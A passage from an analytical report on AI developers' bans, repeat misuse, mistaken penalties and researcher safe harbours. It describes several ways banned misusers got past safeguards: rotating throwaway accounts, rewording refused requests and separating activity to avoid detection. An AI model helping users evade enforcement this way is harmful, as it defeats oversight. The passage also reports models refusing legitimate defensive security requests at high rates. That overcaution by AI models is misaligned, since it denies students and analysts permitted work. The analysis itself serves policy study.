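Developers could use the same cooperation to measure displacement. Two companies could convert their users' phone numbers into codes and compare those instead of sharing the numbers. They could then count how many people opened an account with the second company in the month after the first banned them. They would also need a comparison group of similar users who weren't banned, because many people use more than one chatbot. If 8% of the banned users and 3% of the comparison group opened an account with the second company, the ban would have moved about 5% of the banned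 users. The estimate would miss anyone who changed their number, bought access from a reseller or downloaded a model.

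## What do AI developers' own reports show about repeat misuse?

Some groups come back after AI developers ban them, but the developers' reports don't show how many. Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, and OpenAI describes some of the groups behind the accounts it has banned, but neither has published a repeat violation rate.

### Anthropic's ban counts

Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

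| Period | Accounts banned | Change from the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | n/a |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | −37% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | +110% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | +686% |

Anthropic's count of bans would rise if more people misused Claude in 2026, if Anthropic caught a larger share of those who did, or if bans failed to deter people and Anthropic kept banning the same ones. It could also rise for reasons that have little to do with misuse.

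In August, Anthropic (2025) gave violations of its usage policy as the only reason for warnings, suspensions and bans. By the following January, Anthropic (2026) had added violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. Its total of bans could therefore include people who used Claude harmlessly from an unsupported country, as well as people who misused it. It could also include people who opened fake accounts to collect free credit, although Anthropic doesn't list fraud separately. Anthropic may have counted such bans from the start and only changed the wording later.

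Anthropic also counts banned accounts rather than banned people. The reseller network described earlier ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. If Anthropic had banned all of them every week and the reseller had replaced them each time, that network would have added 520,000 bans in six months. At that rate, 22 networks of the same size could have produced all 11.4 million bans.

Without the total number of accounts, readers also cannot tell whether the share of accounts banned rose. For example, if Anthropic had 100 million accounts in late 2025 and 800 million in early 2026, it would have banned a little over 1.4% of them in each period.

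Developers' reports leave out lighter penalties, such as warnings, and this is their most important omission for judging graduated enforcement. Suppose a developer warns a million first-time violators and later bans the 100,000 who break the rules again. If it had banned all million immediately, it would have reported ten times as many bans for the same number of first offences. A rise in bans may therefore mean only that a developer has become stricter.

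Anthropic could break down its total bans by reason, which would distinguish bans on students from bans on ransomware gangs. It already breaks down its child-safety figures. Of the 15,079 reports it sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known abuse material, and 2,018 came from a classifier for new material. It would be even more useful if Anthropic also reported how many bans were on people it had banned before.

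### What happened after OpenAI's bans

OpenAI's threat reports come closer to measuring repeat misuse, because they describe groups of people rather than counting accounts. Six of these reports, published between February 2025 and July 2026, contain 35 case studies. Only six of the case studies describe specifically what a group did after OpenAI banned some of its accounts. Most of the rest end with the ban, sometimes with a note that OpenAI shared information with other companies or the authorities.

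The six case studies cover six operations, all of which tried to influence public opinion while hiding who was behind them.

| Operation | OpenAI's earlier action | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Stop News (Russia) | Exposed in October 2024 | New ChatGPT accounts made content for the same websites |
| STORM-2035 (Iran) | Disrupted in August 2024 | OpenAI found and banned more accounts by February 2025, and again by June 2025 |
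| IUVM (Iran) | Disrupted in 2024 | OpenAI banned an account that was writing articles for its website by February 2025 |
| High Five (Philippines) | Banned in 2025 | The operators tried several times to return |
| Nine-emdash Line (China) | Banned in 2025 | Some of its social media accounts kept posting |
| Empowering Ghana | Banned in November 2024 | It kept posting until the day after an election, then stopped |

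Four of these operations returned to ChatGPT or tried to, but two-thirds is not a reliable estimate of how many banned groups come back. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and a group that returns gives it something new to write about, unlike one that gives up. OpenAI does not report, in any of the 35 cases, that it later searched for a banned group and found no trace of it.

By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks and had labelled two of them "recidivist". Calculating a return rate of about 5% from these figures would be misleading, because OpenAI would list a returning group as new if it didn't recognise it.

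In some cases it is unclear whether the same people returned after a ban. In early 2025 OpenAI banned people who were using ChatGPT to apply for remote jobs under false identities, in a scheme that resembled known North Korean ones. By June it had banned similar accounts, whose users had automated some of their CV writing. These later users may have been the same people or others working from the same instructions.

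OpenAI doesn't mention a warning or suspension before the ban in any of the 35 cases, most of which involve organised groups rather than individuals. The cases are therefore evidence about bans on some of the most determined violators, and can't show whether escalating penalties deter other people.

### The Stop News case

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* contains the company's fullest account of a returning group, Stop News. The operation's websites pose as news outlets in Africa and the UK, and publish articles that praise Russia's role in Africa and criticise France, the United States and Ukraine. OpenAI thinks a marketing company runs the operation, partly because it used the same ChatGPT accounts to write advertisements for Russian businesses, including unlicensed gambling.

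The operators had previously made an unusually large number of images with ChatGPT, but when they came back, they made few and concentrated on text. VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign manipulation online, also noticed a steep fall in AI-generated images from the operation after OpenAI and Meta published reports on the operation.

They had also started making short news videos. An operator would paste a long Russian text into ChatGPT and ask for a video script, then a French translation, then a description and hashtags. Some channels used an AI-generated newsreader. ChatGPT doesn't seem to have made the newsreader, and OpenAI couldn't confirm which service did. For the most elaborate videos, the operators split a script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a prompt for each, apparently to use with another company's video model.

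So the operation survived, but it relied on ChatGPT for less of its work. This may be displacement, if the operators moved their image generation to companies less likely to notice them. Or video may have suited TikTok and YouTube better. The timing of the fall in images suggests that exposure had some effect, but OpenAI banned the accounts and published its findings at around the same time, so it is hard to tell whether the bans or the publication mattered.

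Few people saw the results. By August 2025 the operation's main account on X had 172 followers, and its most shared post had four retweets. Its most popular TikTok video had 63,300 views, but OpenAI found no sign that the media or other users had shared the videos. OpenAI lowered its rating of the operation's impact from 3 to 2 on a six-point scale. It had based the original rating largely on partnerships with British websites, which other researchers later found to be probably fictional, so the ban doesn't explain the lower rating.

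OpenAI doesn't say how soon the operators returned or how long their new accounts lasted, so the ban could have achieved very little or a great deal. It achieved more the longer they took to return and the sooner OpenAI caught them when they did.

### Groups that shrank, went quiet or carried on

The Iranian operation STORM-2035 came back at least twice. In early 2025 OpenAI banned five accounts used to write content for websites and social media accounts tied to STORM-2035 or to IUVM, another Iranian operation. One user wrote for both and seems to have reworded ChatGPT's articles before publishing them, possibly to avoid detection.

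The operation was smaller when it next returned. In 2024 it had used ChatGPT to write for X, Instagram and several websites. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, June 2025) reports that the operation's new accounts produced only tweets, usually about a dozen at a time. A typical tweet got between 150 and 350 views and no likes.

This could be partial deterrence, like the shorter intrusions in the warning-banner experiments. The operators may have decided to risk less on a service that had already caught them. But OpenAI thinks they were trying harder to keep different parts of their work separate. In that case, they may have kept producing the articles through accounts that OpenAI didn't connect to the tweets, or with another company's model.

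A marketing company in the Philippines ran High Five, an operation that wrote thousands of comments praising the country's president. OpenAI had technical and behavioural evidence suggesting that the company tried several times to return after the first ban. OpenAI doesn't say whether any attempt succeeded. The repeated attempts suggest that the bans were at least a nuisance, because a company with a reliable account would have had less reason to keep trying.

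In November 2024, OpenAI banned accounts that were promoting one candidate in Ghana's presidential election. The operation's website and social media accounts stayed active for at least another week, then apparently stopped on 8 December, the day after the vote. The end of the election campaign is a much better explanation for this than the ban, but someone who first checked in January could easily have credited the ban.

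Nine-emdash Line used ChatGPT to write posts attacking the Philippine president and Hong Kong's democracy activists. After OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts, journalists at Philstar.com, a Philippine news site, found some of its X accounts still running. OpenAI doesn't say who or what was writing those accounts' posts by then.

Nine-emdash Line may have reappeared in 2026. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes an X account that posted a cartoon made by a newly banned group of ChatGPT users. The account had also posted images of the Philippine president that Nine-emdash Line's accounts had shared earlier. OpenAI decided that this wasn't enough evidence to connect the two operations. A developer with a lower standard of proof would have recorded another returning group, so any published repeat rate would depend partly on how much evidence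 the developer requires to link two operations.

Some operations barely need the AI model they lose access to. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre in Latin America run by Russian operatives. Local employees, who apparently didn't know who they were working for, produced much of its published research and could continue that work without ChatGPT.

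Other violators already use several models. The October 2025 report mentions an operation that Anthropic exposed earlier that year and that OpenAI linked to an actor it had banned in 2024 under the name A2Z. This is the clearest public example of the same violator using two leading developers' models. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the actor had been using both ChatGPT and Claude all along or switched to Claude after the ban, and the ban displaced misuse only if the actor switched.

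### How violators prepare for a ban

Some violators expect to lose their accounts and plan for it. A Russian speaker developing malware that OpenAI calls ScopeCreep signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses. They used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another.

The person behind the ScopeCreep malware abandoned accounts before they were banned, so penalties couldn't escalate and the bans took nothing away. OpenAI still found the accounts and worked with the company that hosted the malware to remove it from public view. The removal probably hindered this person more than the bans did, because ScopeCreep spread by posing as a popular add-on for video games.

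The Chinese team behind one of the operations that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 had planned for enforcement in writing. In a report about Facebook, it recommended keeping backup accounts and separating their activity so that Facebook wouldn't notice the coordination. The team seems to have hardly considered OpenAI's monitoring, since it used ChatGPT to help write its reports, which allowed OpenAI to read about its methods.

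OpenAI mentions people working in a Cambodian romance scam who told ChatGPT what they did, for instance by giving their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. Publicising bans might deter some people this careless, but it would teach others to be more discreet.

Scammers are the only group for which OpenAI says what generally happens after enforcement. It says they "very often" try to restart and change some of their methods, especially in large scam centres, but it doesn't say how many try or how many succeed.

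The threat of prosecution may worry some people who misuse AI more than losing a chatbot account, which is a much lighter penalty. Some users at a scam centre, probably in Myanmar, asked ChatGPT about the criminal penalties for running online scams. Their questions don't show that fear of prison changed anyone's behaviour.

Many people working in scam operations may not be free to stop. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in the Cambodian border city of Poipet that used ChatGPT to keep track of workers' debts, salary deductions and fines. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. A worker held in a compound can't quit scamming to avoid losing an account. The penalty would have to influence the bosses, who can give the worker another login.

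OpenAI says it took steps to make it harder for this network to regain access. It hasn't described the steps or reported whether they worked.

### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 Claude accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study includes only accounts with enough detail to match the user's activities to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

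They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together how threatening the user seemed, how much Claude contributed and how much damage the user did or could have done. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

Guru and colleagues found that more users were asking for help inside networks they had already broken into. For example, account discovery, in which an attacker looks for valid accounts to use, rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. The researchers see this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations.

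These figures can't show whether the bans deterred anyone, because the study includes only accounts that Anthropic banned and covers only what users did before the ban. They are not evidence that bans failed to discourage the most dangerous users, or that bans contributed to the fall in phishing.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The way they selected accounts could also have produced it. If Anthropic bans someone after one or two suspicious requests, there may be too little activity to analyse, and the account drops out of the study. So the sample probably leaves out many of the cases where enforcement worked fastest.

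Suppose that in the first half of the year, 400 accounts had enough detail to study, and 134 of them (about 33%) were medium risk or higher. In the second half, Anthropic catches the same number of these riskier users but bans low-risk users so quickly that only 105 of them leave enough detail to study. The riskier share rises to 134 out of 239, or 56%, although the number of riskier users hasn't changed.

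The study also treats accounts and people as the same thing. Guru and colleagues refer to "832 actors", but one person working like ScopeCreep's developer could account for dozens of them. The sample is also small. Anthropic banned more than 1,700 times as many accounts in the second half of 2025 alone, though most of those probably had nothing to do with hacking.

These 832 accounts would still be a good place to start measuring repeat misuse. Anthropic has summarised what each user did, so it should be able to recognise many of them if they return. It could report how many it found on another account within 90 days and whether their risk scores had gone up or down. This would at least give a minimum count of returning users, though it would miss those who changed their habits or moved to another company's model.

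Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. If Anthropic could follow only some users, the number of techniques they employed would therefore be a poor guide to whose return would matter most. What they used the model for would be a better guide. The 54 users who asked for help moving through a compromised network had an average risk score of 56, compared with 47 for the whole sample.

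### Would publishing more help violators?

Developers have good reasons to keep some of their methods secret, because violators respond to what they read. OpenAI found scammers asking ChatGPT to leave out long dashes after people online had spent months discussing them as a sign of AI-written text. Stop News cut back on AI images after two companies had described its use of them. If a developer explained exactly how it recognises returning users, those users would know what to change.

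Misusers would learn much less from a repeat violation rate. Suppose a developer announces that it banned 10,000 people for fraud in the spring and found 1,200 of them on new accounts within 90 days. A phisher would learn that some people try again and that the developer catches some of them, but not whether it recognised them by their payment cards, devices or writing. The phisher also couldn't work out their own chances of avoiding detection, because nobody knows how many of the other 8,800 gave up and how many returned undetected.

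The more serious problem, as with Meta's strike figures, is that a developer could lower its repeat rate just by searching less carefully for returning users. It could make the figure harder to misread by also publishing how long those users' accounts had been open when it found them. That time would probably go up if the developer searched less carefully.

Publishing details can also help other developers catch people who misuse AI. OpenAI connected A2Z to the operation on Claude because Anthropic had published a detailed report on it. Neither company could have learned from its own records alone that the same actor was using both services.

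The EU's Digital Services Act requires Anthropic to publish reports on its content moderation, enforcement and complaint handling, but these probably won't provide the missing figures. The first report covers May to December 2025. The reports apply only to certain features of Claude.ai, the company's chat service. In the study of 832 accounts, 80% of the users had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the reports probably leave out much of the most dangerous activity.

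## What do mistaken penalties cost, and do they weaken deterrence?

A mistaken penalty takes access away from someone who did nothing wrong. If such mistakes are common, they also weaken deterrence, because following the rules no longer protects people from penalties. Escalating penalties protect most innocent users from an occasional error, but not people whose ordinary work keeps triggering the same filter. Anthropic publishes how many bans it reverses after appeals, but that number doesn't measure how many bans were mistaken.

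### How warnings protect innocent users

Suppose a developer's filters wrongly flag each legitimate user on 0.1% of days. The chance that a user goes a year without a flag is 0.999^365, or 69%. If one flag leads to a ban, the other 31% of legitimate users lose their accounts within the year. If a ban takes three flags, only 0.6% do, because most wrongly flagged users get only one or two.

| Flags needed for a ban | Innocent users banned within one year | Innocent users banned within five years, if flags never expire |
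|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 84% |
| 2 | 5% | 54% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 28% |

The protection wears off if flags never expire. After five years, even the three-flag rule has caught more than a quarter of these innocent users. If each flag expired after 90 days, the rule would catch fewer than 1% of them.

Several flags are also much better evidence of misuse than one. Suppose a service has a million users, including 1,000 phishers whom its filters flag on 10% of days. On a typical day, the filters flag about 100 phishers and 1,000 innocent people, so if the developer banned everyone flagged, ten out of eleven bans would be mistaken. Over 30 days, about 590 phishers but only four innocent users would receive at least three flags.

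### When the same person keeps getting flagged

These figures assume that false flags are independent, meaning that one false flag doesn't make another more likely. That may be roughly true for someone who occasionally words a request badly, but not for a security researcher who analyzes malware for a living or a biologist who studies dangerous pathogens.

If the same service also had 1,000 security researchers, and the filters flagged them as often as they flagged the phishers, about 590 of the researchers would also reach three flags within 30 days. Half the people the developer banned would then be innocent. A third flag shows that a person keeps triggering the filters, but they could be doing so as part of their job.

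Automated filters are likely to repeat their mistakes. A model that misclassifies one question about malware, for example, will probably misclassify the next. Anthropic detects violations with versions of Claude that it has prompted or trained to recognise particular kinds of misuse, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of clustering in models' refusals. It examined 2,390 legitimate requests that students had made to AI models while defending computer systems in a cybersecurity competition. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but 43.8% of those about making a system harder to attack, 34.3% of those about analysing malware, and none about reading logs. If a developer counted each refusal as a strike, a student analysing malware would reach three strikes after about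 nine requests.

The models refused students' requests more often when they mentioned the competition or the student's defensive role (21.8%) than when they didn't (11.6%). When the researchers removed these statements, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to associate such claims with misuse because attackers make them too.

The study tested models from 2024 and measured refusals rather than penalties. Developers don't necessarily treat the two alike. OpenAI, for example, tells users that an extra safety check on a biology or cybersecurity request doesn't by itself mean they broke the rules. But under its API rules for biology, an organisation can lose access after repeated high-risk ratings, and a laboratory's requests might well keep getting such ratings.

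A faulty filter can also penalize many people at once. In January 2026 Anthropic tightened its safeguards against outside software posing as Claude Code. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* reports that the change automatically banned some users by mistake, and that the company was reversing those bans. Requiring three flags before a ban wouldn't have helped someone who used the affected software every day, because they would have reached that limit in three days.

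### What Anthropic's appeals show

Anthropic has published the number of appeals and reversals for four six-month periods, in *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and the January and July 2026 editions of the latter.

| Period | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals upheld | Reversals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% | 1.4 |
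| January to June 2025 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 1.4 |
| July to December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% | 1.2 |
| January to June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% | 3.7 |

Neither the 3% nor the 11% is an error rate. In early 2026 Anthropic received about 35 appeals for every 1,000 bans, so nearly everyone it banned accepted the decision or didn't bother to contest it. A reseller with thousands of accounts may find it easier to open new ones than to appeal. An innocent student may also open a new account, or switch to another chatbot.

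The true number of mistakes is therefore very uncertain. If the 42,000 reversed bans were Anthropic's only errors in early 2026, about 0.4% of its bans were mistaken. If unappealed bans were mistaken as often as appealed ones, there were about 1.2 million mistakes. The true number could even be below 42,000, because Anthropic may have reversed some correct bans to give violators a second chance. It may also have rejected appeals from innocent people, which would raise the number.

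The jump from 3% to 11% is hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, perhaps including the faulty bans in January, or reviewed appeals more generously. The mix of people appealing may also have changed, and bans for using Claude from an unsupported country might be easier to contest than bans for fraud.

Comparing companies doesn't help much either. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, approved 42% of European users' appeals in the second half of 2025. That figure includes appeals over individual posts, which people may contest for different reasons than they contest losing an account. A company that makes appealing difficult could also reverse few penalties without making fewer mistakes.

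The table leaves out people whom Anthropic warned by mistake, because only banned users can file these appeals. Anthropic asks anyone who disputes a warning to email instead, and it doesn't publish how many do. A developer could estimate its error rate by having staff re-examine a random sample of its warnings and bans, including uncontested ones.

### When a whole organisation pays

In April 2026 Anthropic cut off more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* describes the notice, in which Anthropic said that its systems had detected many signs of violations and that its staff had reviewed them. The notice didn't name the rule Belo was accused of breaking. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on X and later wrote that the ban was apparently a false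 positive.

Belo's staff lost their conversation histories and Claude's connections to their other tools until Anthropic restored access. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), that took 15 hours, and it's unclear whether the bad publicity influenced the decision. A firm without a large social media following might have waited longer. If the ban was a mistake, the case also shows that human review doesn't always catch mistaken bans.

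A fixed limit on flags works especially badly for organisations. If a firm has 1,000 innocent users and the filters wrongly flag each of them on 0.1% of days, the firm will average one false flag a day. If the limit is three flags for the whole account, the firm will typically reach it in about three days. A fair limit has to allow for the number of users or requests, and outsiders can't check whether a developer's limit does.

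The argument for penalising the organisation is that it can often do more about misuse than the developer can, because it may know its users and can redesign its product. In November 2025 OpenAI suspended FoloToy, a toymaker whose AI teddy bear had discussed sexual fetishes. Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reports that FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only that bear, but then stopped selling all its toys and began a company-wide safety audit. The toymaker resumed sales later that month, and Futurism found that its products had apparently regained access to OpenAI's models.

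The penalty may not fully explain this customer's response, because a consumer group had just published an alarming report about the bear, which would have worried any toymaker. The problem was also in the product itself, which FoloToy could fix, whereas a firm can't always tell which of its users is about to misuse its software.

Firms may also police their users too harshly. Suppose a user pays a firm $20 a month, and the firm thinks keeping them carries a 1% chance each month of losing its $10,000 monthly income. The expected loss of $100 exceeds the $20 payment, so dropping the user makes financial sense even if the firm believes they are a legitimate malware analyst. The AI developer wouldn't count this as a mistaken ban, because the firm closed the account.

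Safety identifiers keep a block on one user from affecting the rest of the firm, but they can make a mistake harder to undo. OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier, so a wrongly blocked user would need a new one to return. That would look to OpenAI much like the ban evasion it asks its customers to prevent.

### Protection for researchers

Safety researchers often have to break a usage policy on purpose, because they can't test a model's safeguards without trying to get past them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. It left out most of the details to protect the researchers. In one case it described, the image-generation company Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its model copied existing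 works, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

Longpre and colleagues also described researchers who delayed their work, shared their findings with only a small circle or chose less sensitive topics. Some preferred Meta's Llama models, which they could run on their own computers without risking the loss of an account. So penalties can push research as well as misuse elsewhere, leaving the most widely used models less thoroughly tested. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who still do this research, so we can't tell from it how many others gave up.

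Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments:

- **A legal safe harbour.** The developer promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws.
- **A technical safe harbour.** The developer makes reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, offers a transparent appeal and reinstates anyone it suspended by mistake.

In return, researchers would avoid harming other users, report flaws promptly, and keep them confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The developer wouldn't have sole discretion over who counts as acting in good faith.

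Any phisher could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and other trusted organisations could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of that access. Otherwise, developers could review a suspension afterwards and require the researcher to show that they had followed the rules. A phisher who had emailed real victims couldn't show this. But researchers could still lose their accounts while they waited for a review.

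Developers have since adopted parts of this proposal. OpenAI extended its legal protection to some research on model safety after reading an early draft. In March 2026, it also began paying outsiders who report ways to abuse its products, even if the problem isn't a conventional security flaw (OpenAI, 2026). By contrast, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes adversarial testing of its models.

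Both companies also give safety researchers free credit, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) notes that the companies' standard usage policies still apply. A researcher granted $1,000 in credit can therefore still be banned.

Others have tried to set a common standard. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) offers both a standard form for reporting flaws and legal wording that developers can copy. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) reports that participating companies promise not to take legal action over such research, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside testing.

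Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes some safeguards for approved security professionals, is closer to a technical safe harbour. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that one customer published, Anthropic limited its approval to a single organisation and the uses described in the application, and said it would continue to monitor the customer and could withdraw the approval. The program should spare many malware analysts from false flags, but it is less useful to independent researchers who don't yet know what their tests will involve.

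### What mistakes do to deterrence

Becker's formula leaves out the chance of a penalty for someone who obeys the rules. What deters people is the difference between the two risks:

deterrent effect = (chance of a ban if you violate − chance if you don't) × loss from a ban

Mistaken bans weaken deterrence by reducing what people gain from following the rules, but the effect is small when mistakes are rare. Suppose losing an account would cost someone $1,000, and violators have a 50% chance of a ban each year. If the developer never bans innocent users, following the rules saves a would-be violator $500 on average. If it bans 31% of innocent users, as under the one-flag rule above, following the rules saves only $190. Under the three-flag rule, which bans 0.6% of innocent users, the saving is $494.

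A malware analyst who expects to be banned whether or not they obey the rules has nothing to gain from obeying them. But most malware analysts probably don't want to misuse AI, so mistakenly banning them mainly disrupts their work and does less to weaken deterrence.

Mistakes could weaken deterrence more widely by leading customers to prepare for bans. Molina concluded from Belo's ban that customers should never rely on a single supplier. A firm that keeps a second AI supplier ready might lose only $300 from a ban instead of $1,000. The deterrent effect would then fall from $500 to $150, even if the developer never made another mistake.

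People may also stop cooperating with a system they consider unfair, though the evidence from Wikipedia's blocked editors doesn't prove it. No study has measured how a mistaken penalty affects an AI user's later behaviour.

Clearer explanations should reduce some of this damage. Belo couldn't correct its behaviour or argue its case properly without knowing which rule Anthropic thought it had broken. OpenAI tells users to check the notification for the reason and next steps, but some users complain that their notices were too vague to act on.

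Advice for innocent users can also help violators. When OpenAI blocks a cybersecurity request, it suggests that the user try again with a narrower request, focus on defence and leave out unnecessary details about how an attack works. That is sensible advice for a network administrator, but an attacker could use it to disguise the next request. OpenAI warns that rewording a forbidden request doesn't make it acceptable, but a filter may not always detect the reworded version.

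Telling users that they were penalized for fraud would let an innocent person explain the misunderstanding, but would reveal little to a phisher, who already knew they were committing fraud. Naming the exact request that triggered the penalty would do far more to help the phisher avoid the filter next time.
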